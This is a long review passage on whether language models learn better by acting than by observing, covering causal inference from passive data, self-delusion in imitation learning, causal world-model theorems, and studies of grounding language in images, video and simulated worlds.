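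A longer log would not help. In a second house, a timer could switch the heater on at random, and the heater could be so stuffy that it cuts comfort from 83% to 63.5% in any weather. This house would produce the same log as the first, but people should leave the heater on in the first house and off in the second. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observation alone is almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions.

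A learner that controls the heater can avoid the error by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to switch it on. Half of its heater days will then be cold, and its log will approach 77.5% and 55%. But it would still reproduce the misleading log if it switched the heater on whenever the house was cold and then ignored the temperature when comparing the results.

A learner that only watches can also get the right answer if its log includes the weather. It works out comfort separately for cold and mild days, then averages the two with equal weight. This works only if the weather is the only confounder and every combination of weather and heater setting occurs. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) explains why researchers want such methods: they cannot put pregnant women under stress to see how it affects the fetus, so they may have only observation to rely on. To use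 these methods, they must assume something about what causes what.

### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

A learner that relies on the heater log misjudges an action's effect. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses two boxes to illustrate a further problem, which arises when a model learns to act by predicting what an expert would do. One box contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The model trains on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and finds the prize every time.

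Then the model has to choose. It picks a box at random, as its training suggests, and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, though the real chance is one half. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, but the model's choice isn't, because the model picked without information about the prize's location. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. To avoid it, a model must treat its own past actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about anything that came before them.

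In a longer task, the error can persist despite much contrary feedback. Ortega and colleagues also describe a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitating model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best by three, because losses are three times as common on a bad arm. But if the model treats the pull as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. The odds therefore double, and the probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to about 8%.

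In three sample runs of twenty pulls, a model that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm twice, while a model that treated its pulls as interventions found the best arm every time. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) calculates what happens over 2,000 pulls at many levels of noise. In some settings the imitator repeated its first arm indefinitely, so it was right in only one run out of five. Small changes in the noise could make it fail where it had succeeded. The learner that discounted its own pulls matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Engineers had already seen similar behaviour in self-driving systems trained to imitate drivers, which tended to repeat their last steering or braking action.

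A language model acts whenever it writes a token. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who name a paper's author have usually seen the paper, so the name is good evidence of who wrote it. The model then treats its own guess as if such a person had written it, and continues as if Maxwell were the author. More text of the same kind would not fix this, because the model already predicts that text correctly. The problem shrinks when the conversation reveals what a human writer would have known. The paper does not test full-scale language models, so it is unclear how many of the facts those models invent have this cause.

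### Training on one's own actions

To remedy this, Ortega and colleagues let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows, at each step, what they would have done. The loss depends on the probability the model assigned to the expert's action, but the task continues from the model's own action. The model's actions are then no longer good evidence about the hidden facts, and training removes the delusion.

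A recording can't replace the expert here. If the model opens box 1 but the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after the model's choice. Ortega and colleagues left open how to learn such behaviour from demonstrations alone.

Douglas and colleagues showed that an environment can replace the expert. Their model had to open a padlock with fifteen switches, ten of which had the same correct position in every game while the other five varied. After training on games played by demonstrators who knew the whole code, the model greatly overestimated its chance of having opened the lock. A measure of the gap between the predicted and true chances, where zero means no gap, was 1.39. It fell to 0.18 after the model trained further on its own games, labelled by whether the lock had opened, but the model's success rate barely rose, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

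Starting with demonstrations still helped. A model trained only on random play, for the same total number of steps, opened the lock in 0.05% of games. This is a small-scale example of the argument for training on text first. The demonstrations taught most of the code with little training, and practice then corrected something false that they had also taught.

Records of other people's actions can also mislead a model about its own skill. In another of Douglas and colleagues' games, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If the recorded players choose at random, one game in eight is won with three diamonds and two in eight are won after starting with a heart. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third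 of the time, even though it would always follow that diamond with two more. If it repeatedly retrains on its own winning games, that share rises to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games of this kind, repeated retraining approaches the best possible play, provided the model starts with some chance of making every move.

Text-trained language models show a related habit of repeating the action they have seen most often. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a ten-button gambling game and a history in which one button appeared repeatedly. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. For histories with few repetitions, reinforcement learning on the model's own play cut this rate from 70% to 35%, but the rate stayed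 high for long histories.

Models could also avoid this fault without learning from their own actions. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the frequent button only 14% of the time without any such training, although it settled too early on the best button it had tried. Imitation also worked for the small model. When Schmied and colleagues trained it on 32,000 games played by a standard algorithm for such problems, it did about as well as the algorithm. Unlike the expert with the boxes, the algorithm chose its buttons using only results that the learner could also see.

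### Reports of experiments

The best argument for learning from text is that it can contain much more information than the heater log. Someone may write, "I tossed a coin every morning for a year, and we were comfortable on 78% of the days with the heater and 55% of the days without." A reader learns the effect of the heater without touching it. Someone else may write, "We only turn it on when it's freezing", which identifies the confounder. This warns the reader about the raw comparison but isn't enough to calculate the effect. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper.

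Such reports cover only what people have already investigated. Lampinen and colleagues therefore asked whether a learner could pick up a method of experimenting from records of other people's experiments and then use it on something new. Their main test used artificial systems of five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. An expert changed each variable in turn, saw what happened to the rest, and then chose the best intervention for raising a particular variable. A neural network learned by imitating these records, without trying any interventions itself.

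Variable D never affected variable E in the training systems, even indirectly, but the strongest influence on E in the test systems ran through D. The network had to discover this by running its own experiments, then use what it found to raise E. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had gone best or trusting correlations. When Lampinen and colleagues trained it on systems with only linear effects and tested it on nonlinear ones, it still earned over 75% of the best possible reward.

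This success depended on three conditions. First, the network had to be able to intervene during the test. When it could only watch the new system, it did much worse, though still better than with no information. Second, the training had to be varied. It covered 1,277 different patterns of cause and effect; with 428 the network generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly. Third, unlike in the boxes example, the expert's choices did not depend on information the learner lacked, because the records showed experiments whose results the learner could also see.

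In a harder task with coloured, patterned shapes, the networks also needed explanations. In one version, it was impossible to tell from the data which feature caused the reward, because the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once. Networks that had to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. Explanations can therefore teach a network which feature matters when it can't learn this from observation alone.

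Lampinen and colleagues then tried a written version of the task on Chinchilla, a text-only model with 70 billion parameters. The model could change the colour, shape or texture of one of three identical objects and find out whether choosing the altered object earned a reward. After three such experiments, it had to pick from three new objects. Only two of the three features ever earned the reward in the prompt's four worked games, and the test used the third. Chinchilla succeeded when the worked games included explanations and reasoning, but not when they contained only actions and results.

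This ability was fragile. In another version, the expert in the worked games stopped experimenting after finding the answer. When texture was the feature left out, the examples never showed the expert testing it, and performance on texture collapsed. Lampinen and colleagues also chose the best of ten candidate prompts based on scores on the two familiar features. They expect models trained actively to develop more robust strategies than models trained passively.

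Language models can also learn from text which experiments are worth running. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), they favour economically plausible interventions when the variables have meaningful names, such as "unemployment rate", but struggle to plan long series of experiments.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know if it copes well with change. They measure how well it copes by its regret, which is how far its results fall short of the best possible. They prove that an agent with low regret under a sufficiently large range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The lower the regret, the more accurate the model must be.

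One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions to see what happens. To judge risks well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

The theorem covers decisions that do not themselves alter the environment, such as a diagnosis, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a companion result for agents that do alter their environment. Suppose an agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible. Then anyone who can observe its choices can work out the probability P that a given action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

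√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a perfect agent and an outcome with a 50% chance, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any of this. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, which rules out hidden causes like the weather in the heater log.

Both theorems concern what an agent must have learned, and neither requires it to have learned by acting. To test their theorem, Richens and colleagues trained an agent on records of random actions in an artificial world with twenty states. Although the agent hadn't chosen those actions, it learned to pursue long sequences of goals, and the researchers recovered a good model of the world from its behaviour. Random actions make good passive data for the same reason that the coin toss works in the heater example. Richens and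 Everitt warn that, whatever the training method, an agent cannot learn the causal model if the data do not determine it.

### What a controllable environment adds

For a single effect like the heater's, the mathematics settles which passive data are enough.

| What the learner has | Can it work out the effect of setting the heater? |
|---|---|
| A log of heater and comfort | No, however long the log is |
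| The same log with the weather | Yes, if weather is the only confounder and every combination occurs |
| A log of settings chosen by coin toss | Yes, even without the weather |
| An accurate report of a coin-toss trial | Yes, for similar houses |
| Reports of experiments on other things | No, but it may learn how to find out once it can act |

It is still unclear how often ordinary text supplies what a learner needs and how well models separate good reports from misleading ones.

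The distinction between seeing and doing affects some parts of language more than others. A model can learn from frequencies alone which verb form people write after "the dogs", because this only involves seeing. Predicting how a listener will respond to a sentence that the model chooses involves doing. For example, people mostly ask "Are you all right?" when somebody looks unwell, so in transcripts the question often comes before bad news. A model that ignored why people ask would overestimate how often it would hear bad news if it asked people at random.

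An experimenter who controls the environment doesn't have to wait for a suitable record. In the heater example, cold days without the heater make up 5% of the total, so an observer would need about 2,000 days to see a hundred of them, while an experimenter can create a hundred. A simulator can also be reset to the same cold morning, which is impossible in real life, and run once with the heater and once without. If the same chance events are repeated in both runs, any difference in comfort comes from the heater. This comparison answers a question about what would have happened otherwise, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* places on a level above both seeing and doing. The answer holds for the simulated house, and for a real one only as far as the simulation is accurate.

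A learner in such an environment can also choose the test that would resolve its uncertainty. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* cites a proof that n − 1 interventions are sufficient, and sometimes necessary, to find the causal structure of n variables.

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu et al., 2026) measured how much 306 adults benefited from choosing their own tests when working out which of four objects switched on a machine. Some people ran their own tests, while others each watched the tests and results of one person in that group. In a harder version, where the machine needed all of the right objects at once, 69% of those who ran tests identified the right objects, against 45% of those who watched. Both groups saw the same data, so the advantage must have come from something else, perhaps that people test the ideas they are considering at the time. People in a third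 group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% of them succeeded.

Samiei and colleagues also gave the task to six language models, which ran their own tests. In the harder version, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, and DeepSeek's chat model did so in one. Of the 51 people who ran their own tests, 34 found both. None of the models watched another's tests, so the experiment can't show whether choosing the tests helps a language model as it helped people.

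## Whether images and video without action improve language

Photographs and recorded video add perception to text, but not action, feedback or a partner to interact with. If they supplied everything that text lacks, a language model would not need to act. Few studies have given two learners the same words and shown pictures to only one of them. The results differ for word meaning, grammar and the amount of text a learner needs.

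### Learning words from captioned pictures

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, trained small networks on 4,300 to 2.1 million captioned pictures from the web, with 100,000 to 50 million tokens of caption text. Caption-only models read the text without the pictures, and other models received both. Picture-and-word models received each picture with the words of its caption as separate labels, so they could learn that "dog" goes with certain pictures, but not which words tend to appear near "dog" in a sentence.

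On small datasets, the best picture-and-word models beat the caption-only models at judging how related two words are and at predicting features, such as whether apples are edible. By 50 million tokens, the caption-only models matched or beat them. The caption-only models were also better at recognising relations such as synonymy and at telling parts of speech apart, where the picture-and-word models barely beat a model that used only word frequency.

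Models that received both pictures and whole captions mostly didn't combine these strengths. One design, GIT, places the picture's features in front of the caption as if they were its opening tokens. It judged pairs of words almost exactly as the caption-only model did, so it apparently learned the words from neighbouring words and made little use of the pictures.

The pictures helped most with concrete words. On a test of only verbs, the picture-and-word models did worse than the caption-only models, probably because a still photograph contains little information about an action. Pictures also didn't help models recognise that "Wear your shoes" is likelier than "Eat your shoes".

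These results might reflect poor methods of combining pictures and text. In a follow-up, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024), in *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling*, therefore linked pictures only to the first layer of the network, where a word's representation has absorbed little of its context. The training loss became

L = L_next + 0.3 × L_match,

where L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token and L_match rewards the model for matching words to the right picture. With this method, the advantage in word relatedness and feature prediction lasted up to 50 million tokens, the most they tested.

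The method also helped when the models trained on captioned pictures together with ordinary text, either self-published books or transcribed speech to children. It lowered perplexity on unseen ordinary text by about 5%. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so this is a drop of about 0.05 in the loss. Part of the gain came from better predictions of concrete words. The new models predicted verbs no better than text-only models did.

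### One child's head camera

Web captions are written to describe pictures, whereas parents often talk about things that are out of sight. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used more realistic data, recorded by a camera on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period, provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

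Contrastive training moved the model's vector for each frame closer to the vector for the words spoken at that moment and further from the vectors for other utterances. In a simplified example with two utterances, a frame of a ball might have a similarity of 2 to "look at the ball" and 0 to "get in the car". The model then gives the correct match a probability of e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 0.88, and training raises this probability.

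To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | 22 concepts, frames from the child's video | 64 concepts, new pictures on white backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same recordings, utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |

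The shuffled model was trained on the same words and frames with their pairings shuffled, so the main model's success depended on words and objects occurring together. On the new pictures, the main model scored above 50% for only 16 of the 64 concepts.

The model's errors show the limits of learning by association. The adults in the recordings mostly said "hand" when the child was playing in sand, and the model learned to associate "hand" with sand. A child could have corrected this mistake by holding up a hand and hearing what someone called it.

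The tests covered names for things that a picture can show, but not grammar. Vong and colleagues expect verbs and abstract words to be harder because the model learned from separate still frames. The model couldn't choose where to look, but it benefited indirectly from action, since the child's movements, attention and dealings with adults helped determine what the camera recorded. The experiment therefore shows that a passive learner can learn some nouns from an active child's experience, but not that the child's activity was unnecessary.

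### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

Large text-trained models have been trained on far more words about flowers than any child has heard, and they can recover part of the structure of colour and space from text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in such knowledge by asking four models to rate 4,442 words, as people had done in two earlier surveys. Seven scales covered qualities such as pleasantness, emotional arousal and how easy something is to imagine. Six covered the senses, for example how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered movements of parts of the body.

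The table gives the number of scales on which Xu and colleagues found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

| Model | Pretraining data | General qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |

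GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings, so text conveys that kind of knowledge well. Text seems to convey less about movement, perhaps because people rarely write down which muscles they use.

Xu and colleagues then compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. If training on images helped, the newer model in each pair should improve most on scales closely related to sight, such as imageability, and least on scales almost unrelated to it, such as taste. How closely a scale relates to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across scales from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

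This suggests that images help, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in ways that their developers did not disclose. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, later did about as well as GPT-4 on these ratings, which further weakens the case for images. The survey also measures knowledge about experience, which text could in principle supply. Xu and colleagues asked the OpenAI model how much human beings experience a word through the senses, because asking about its own experience produced the reply that it had no body.

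Pictures help small models learn the meanings of concrete nouns, and a model needs some perceptual input to recognize a ball by sight. There is only weak evidence that pictures improve a large model's understanding of words in text, and none of these studies found that still pictures helped with verbs.

### Grammar in the BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, which limits training text to 100 million words, seems well suited to testing whether pictures help with grammar. The table gives results from the 2025 edition, reported by Charpentier and colleagues. The language score averages results on grammar and other tasks, such as world knowledge, and the human-likeness score compares models with people on measures such as reading times.

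| Model | Input | Language score | Human-likeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo (baseline) | Text and images | 55.8 | 4.1 |
| GIT (baseline) | Text and images | 54.7 | 7.6 |
| BitMar (the track's only entry) | Text and images | 49.0 | −9.3 |
| GPT-2 (baseline) | Text | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-BERT (baseline, highest language score) | Text | 63.0 | 18.5 |

Flamingo, which gives the network access to the picture while it processes the text, and GIT performed about as well as a plain GPT-2. GPT-BERT was trained on the same text as GPT-2, but it had a different network design and was trained to fill in hidden words as well as predict the next token. These changes to the design and training task made a much larger difference than adding pictures.

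The comparison with GPT-2 is not entirely fair, because the models trained on different text. Half of the 100 million words in the image-text corpus were captions. Flamingo and GIT went through the ordinary text four times and the captions sixteen times, so only 200 million of their billion word exposures were ordinary text, compared with all of GPT-2's billion. Harm from the monotonous captions could have cancelled out a benefit from the pictures.

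The images also conveyed little of what vision offers, because the organisers supplied each one as a single vector from a separate network. Ganescu, Salhan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking to Learn*, point out that this format loses much of the information about where things are in the picture. They also found that switching between captioned images and plain text made training unstable. In addition, neither of the concepts tested in 13% of the world-knowledge test's items appeared in the training text.

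Ganescu and colleagues built a model with a gate that decides, for each token, how much to rely on text alone. In simplified form, the model combines two representations as

h = g × h_text + (1 − g) × h_image,

where h_image comes from letting the text consult the picture, and a lower g gives the picture more weight. Nobody told the model which words were visual, yet it gave pictures more weight for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. The average g was 0.34 for very concrete words and 0.43 for very abstract ones, although concreteness explained only a little of the variation.

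The gate did not improve grammar. The model scored 74.3% on BLiMP with the gate and 74.7% without it. Both versions beat Flamingo (70.9%) and GIT (72.2%), but their training data also contained a higher proportion of ordinary text. Adding the word-matching objective from Zhuang and colleagues' second study lowered the score to 70.3%. That objective may have competed with next-token prediction, or may need more detailed images than the challenge provided. Ganescu and colleagues also cite Klerings, Bartelt and Mueller (2024), who found that pictures improved GIT's results on tests with images but had no effect on text-only tests.

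Experiments with these small models still provide no good evidence that training on images improves grammar. But the experiments have serious confounds, so they do not rule out a benefit from richer images paired with more varied language.

### The same text with blank pictures

The best-controlled comparison used much larger models. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received a blank placeholder in place of each image. Both were trained on all the captions, so the captions alone could not explain a difference between them. The full training run contained 250 billion tokens of ordinary text and 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text, and the largest models used 3 billion parameters for each token.

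They measured the benefit of seeing as

gap = (loss with blanks − loss with images) / loss with images.

Images made essentially no difference on ordinary text, where the gap ranged from −0.095% to +0.128% and averaged −0.006%. Average scores were also close on 15 text-only tests in areas such as common sense, mathematics and coding. On text that accompanied images, the models given the images did better, which is unsurprising because a caption is easier to predict with its picture. Their advantage grew by a factor of about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in computing power.

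The exception was spatial reasoning, which Wu and colleagues tested with written problems and no images. During the training of the largest pair of models, the one given images kept a fairly steady lead in locating things, navigating and planning moves, and a less consistent lead in geometry and physical commonsense. This looks like transfer from vision to a part of functional competence, but the evidence comes from one pair of models, and the result might change if the training were repeated with different random starting values.

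Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, obtained a compatible result with video. They trained models from scratch on 520 billion tokens of text, with or without 520 billion tokens of other material. Models trained with added video without captions predicted web text as well as the text-only model or very slightly better. Those trained with added captioned images predicted it worse. Captions whose wording was further from ordinary web text tended to do more harm, so Tong and colleagues blame the captions rather than vision. This supports the suspicion that captions made the BabyLM models worse. On a separate collection of notes, however, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone.

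Their video results also bear on whether watching can substitute for acting. A model learned to predict what a robot's camera would show after a given movement, using recordings of robots it did not control. Replacing half of these recordings with general video improved the navigation plans that researchers derived from the model's predictions, and results were competitive even when robot recordings made up only about 1% of the training data. General video therefore taught much of what the task required, but the model still needed some recordings that linked movements to their results. Because the task measured only navigation, it does not show whether video improves language.

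Adding vision to a trained language model can make it worse at text tasks. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026), fine-tuning a small Qwen model on image-text examples lowered its score on a school mathematics test by 23.5 points, or by 18.6 points if the model had first trained on video. The cause may be the lack of text-only examples in the fine-tuning data rather than the images themselves. Other developers have reduced such losses by including some text-only examples.

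### How much text pictures can save

A model that learns the same language from fewer words is more data-efficient, even if its final score is no higher. In Zhuang and colleagues' first study, the advantage of pictures had disappeared by 50 million tokens, or about 32 million words. That is roughly half the most a child hears by the age of five, according to their second study. The second study's method still had an advantage at that point, and they did not test where it ends. *Language with Vision* (2022) also found that vision substantially improved word representations learned from small collections of text, and concluded that models with vast amounts of text do not need it.

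Wu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with thousands of times more training text than any of Zhuang and colleagues' studies used. As the amount of ordinary text increased, models trained with and without images improved at almost the same rate, so images barely reduced the amount of text needed. No experiment here tests one method across the range between these two scales. The BabyLM results fall at the lower end of that range, but the difference in text makes them hard to use.

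A word count also leaves out the images used in training. Zhuang and colleagues' models relied on an image network already trained on a large separate collection of photographs, much as a BabyLM student model can benefit from all the text its teacher model was trained on.

Better labels may reduce the amount of data a model needs more than extra pictures would. Vong and colleagues estimate that their model learned as much from one frame with a direct label, such as "ball", as from at least seven frames paired with whatever an adult happened to be saying. A child can request such a label by pointing at something and waiting for a parent to name it, but a model can't request one from a recording.

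## Whether acting in simulated worlds improves language

In a simulated room, a learner can walk up to an object, look at it from several sides and find out whether it is the one somebody asked for. Since 2017, several groups have trained small agents or language models with experience from such rooms. Most measured whether the learner followed instructions, and few tested its language in any other way. Hardly any compared the learner with one that had the same experience without choosing the actions.

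### Learning words by bumping into things

Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, trained a neural network that started with no vocabulary. In each episode, the agent stood at one end of a small virtual room, saw two rotating objects at the other end and received one word, such as "pencil". It could make eight kinds of movement and typically needed about 60 moves to reach an object. The reward was 10 for bumping into the right object, −10 for bumping into the wrong one and 0 for running out of time.

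The agent learned 56 words: 40 shapes, ten colours, and a few patterns, shades and directions. It learned slowly at first and then suddenly sped up, much as toddlers do. The slow start was partly because it had to learn to move and to tell objects from walls, but knowing some words also helped it learn more. Hill and colleagues compared two agents that could already see and move, and the one that knew 20 words learned new words faster than the one that knew two.

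The researchers controlled the room, so they could also vary which words the agent was given and when. One agent started with two shape words and received more only when its average reward over 1,000 trials reached 9.8, which means it was right about 99% of the time. It learned all 40 shape words sooner than an agent given all 40 from the start.

Another experiment found that the other words an agent learned affected how it interpreted an ambiguous one. During training, "dax" always referred to a black pencil, so it could have meant the colour or the shape. The agent then had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had otherwise learned eight colour words, or eight colour words and eight shape words, tended to choose by colour. An agent that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words tended to choose by shape, as young children do.

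The agent learned individual words by grounding them directly. Its instructions were one word long, so it had no grammar to learn, and the study had no passive learner for comparison. Acting was therefore one way to learn names, but the model trained on a child's head-camera recordings had learned some names without acting.

Reward may not be the main source of such learning. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues gave an agent a very similar task with 59 words. With reward alone, it learned nothing in millions of episodes. It learned fastest when it also had to predict what it would see after its next movement, which instruction word fitted the current view, and how much reward to expect. Predicting a word from a view is close to training on captioned pictures. The agent in the other 2017 study learned from reward alone, so the result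 depends on details of the set-up. But that agent also learned faster with an added prediction task.

### Many views, or control over them

An agent that knows "lift" and "pencil" should be able to lift a pencil even if it has only ever lifted other things. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested this in a 3D room, where the agent had 26 actions, in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*. The agent learned to find every object but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. It was also over 90% accurate at putting objects on a bed or a tray when it had only practised lifting them.

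"Not" was harder for the agent to learn. It practised instructions such as "find something that is not a box" in a room with two objects, where random choices would be right half the time. After practising "not" with six objects, it was right only 40% of the time with new ones. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other objects used in training. Accuracy rose to 60% after practice with 40 objects and to 78% after practice with 100. This improvement came from the variety of words and objects, which a passive learner could also have.

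The agent's viewpoint also mattered. The researchers built a flat grid version of the putting task with the same instructions, and reduced the number of objects in the 3D room to match the grid.

| World | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Grid, seen whole from above | 40% |
| Grid, seen through a window that moves with the agent | 60% |
| 3D room, seen from the agent's position | 63% |

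Most of the advantage of the 3D room therefore came from a view centred on the agent. A learner that controls nothing can get such a view from head-camera recordings.

Their most direct test of acting used instructions such as "find a red ball", whose combinations of colour and shape had not occurred in training. One network was given a still picture of two objects and output "left" or "right" for the position of the named object. Another, identical except for its last layer, controlled an agent that walked to the object. On the new combinations, the still-picture network scored 80% and the agent 100%.

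However, the agent had the advantage of both choosing its movements and seeing each object from many positions. Hill and colleagues credit the variety of views and compare it to data augmentation, which enlarges a training set by altering its pictures. The main comparison did not include a network that received the agent's recorded views without choosing any of them, which would have separated the two explanations.

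It is also unclear how much of this generalisation is linguistic. In a separate grid task, some agents received no words and had to discover by trial and error which kind of object earned a reward. On new combinations of colour and shape, their performance dropped about as little as that of agents given instructions. The environment may have improved how the agents organised what they saw, and any benefit for language may have followed from that.

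### A physics model joined to a language model

In *PIGLeT*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) tried to teach a language model what actions do to objects. They used THOR, a simulated house in which a robot can fill a mug, slice an apple or break a vase. The simulator describes each object by 42 attributes, such as size, temperature and whether it is broken.

PIGLeT has two parts. The physics part, with 17 million parameters, receives the attributes of two objects and an action, and predicts the objects' attributes after the action. It learned from 280,000 recorded changes. The language part, with 117 million parameters, learned from Wikipedia and books. The researchers connected the two parts using only 500 changes that people had described in English, so that the language part could turn a sentence such as "the robot throws the vase" into a form the physics part could use.

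In the main test, a model received the objects' attributes and an English description of an action, and had to predict every attribute of each object correctly after the action. The 500 English training examples left out 30 kinds of object, including mugs. The comparison models included Google's 11-billion-parameter T5, trained on the same 500 examples, and GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt.

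| Model | Objects in the English examples | Objects left out | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGLeT | 83.8% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 79.5% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
| GPT-3 | 22.4% | 21.4% | 22.4% |
| Predicting that nothing changes | 29.9% | 24.0% | 25.5% |

T5 was only about four points behind PIGLeT on objects that appeared in the English examples. It was much further behind on the other objects, which had appeared only in its text, whereas PIGLeT's physics part was trained on them in the simulator. T5 never received the 280,000 recorded changes, so the comparison shows that this information is valuable, but not that T5 would have failed to learn it from a written version.

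PIGLeT did not choose any of the actions either. A script picked household tasks and objects at random and carried them out, because Zellers and colleagues found that aimless exploration missed many interesting events. They describe this as learning through interaction, but the network only trained on data from the script's actions.

People also rated, from −1 to 1, the sentences that PIGLeT wrote about the result of an action. The comparison model had the same language part and the same descriptions of objects, but could not use the physics part to predict what would happen. Fluency was almost the same with the prediction (0.92) as without it (0.91). Faithfulness to what had happened rose from −0.13 to 0.22 with the prediction, still far below the 0.71 for sentences written by people. The recorded experience made the sentences more accurate but hardly more fluent, so the gain was in what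 Mahowald and colleagues call functional competence.

Text about the objects still helped. In another version, the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned any of the 30 objects from the language part's pretraining text. This version still correctly predicted what would happen to mugs about 80% of the time, although the word "mug" never appeared in that text. But the ordinary version, pretrained with those sentences included, scored roughly seven points higher across the 30 objects.

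### A small agent against an 11-billion-parameter model

In *ScienceWorld*, Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) make the most striking claim for acting. They built a text-only world with ten locations and 30 kinds of task from elementary school science. For example, to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, an agent has to fetch it from the kitchen, wire it into a circuit with a battery and a bulb, see whether the bulb lights up, and put the fork in the correct box. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for completing parts of it.

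An agent with 1.5 million parameters, trained by acting in a simulated world, outscored models with 11 billion parameters that had been trained to answer science questions and then to imitate recorded solutions, though all the scores were low.

| Agent | Parameters | Training in ScienceWorld | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRN | 1.5 million | Own play | 0.17 |
| KG-A2C | 5.5 million | Own play | 0.11 |
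| T5, copying actions | 11 billion | Recorded solutions | 0.08 |
| T5, also told the reward still to come | 11 billion | Recorded solutions | 0.08 |
| CALM | 131 million | Recorded solutions to suggest actions, own play to choose among them | 0.05 |

An agent that chose valid actions at random scored about 0.03 on average across the 30 tasks. On one task, finding a non-living thing and putting it in a box, it scored 0.63 and beat every trained agent. DRRN scored 0.04 or less on the melting, boiling and freezing tasks.

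DRRN and T5 differed in more than whether they had learned by acting. At each step, DRRN scored a list of valid commands it was given. T5 had to generate its own commands, and the program ran the highest-ranked one that was also on the list. Wang and colleagues report that the large models tended to suggest few valid commands. Part of their low score therefore reflects difficulty phrasing commands as the simulator required, rather than difficulty understanding science.

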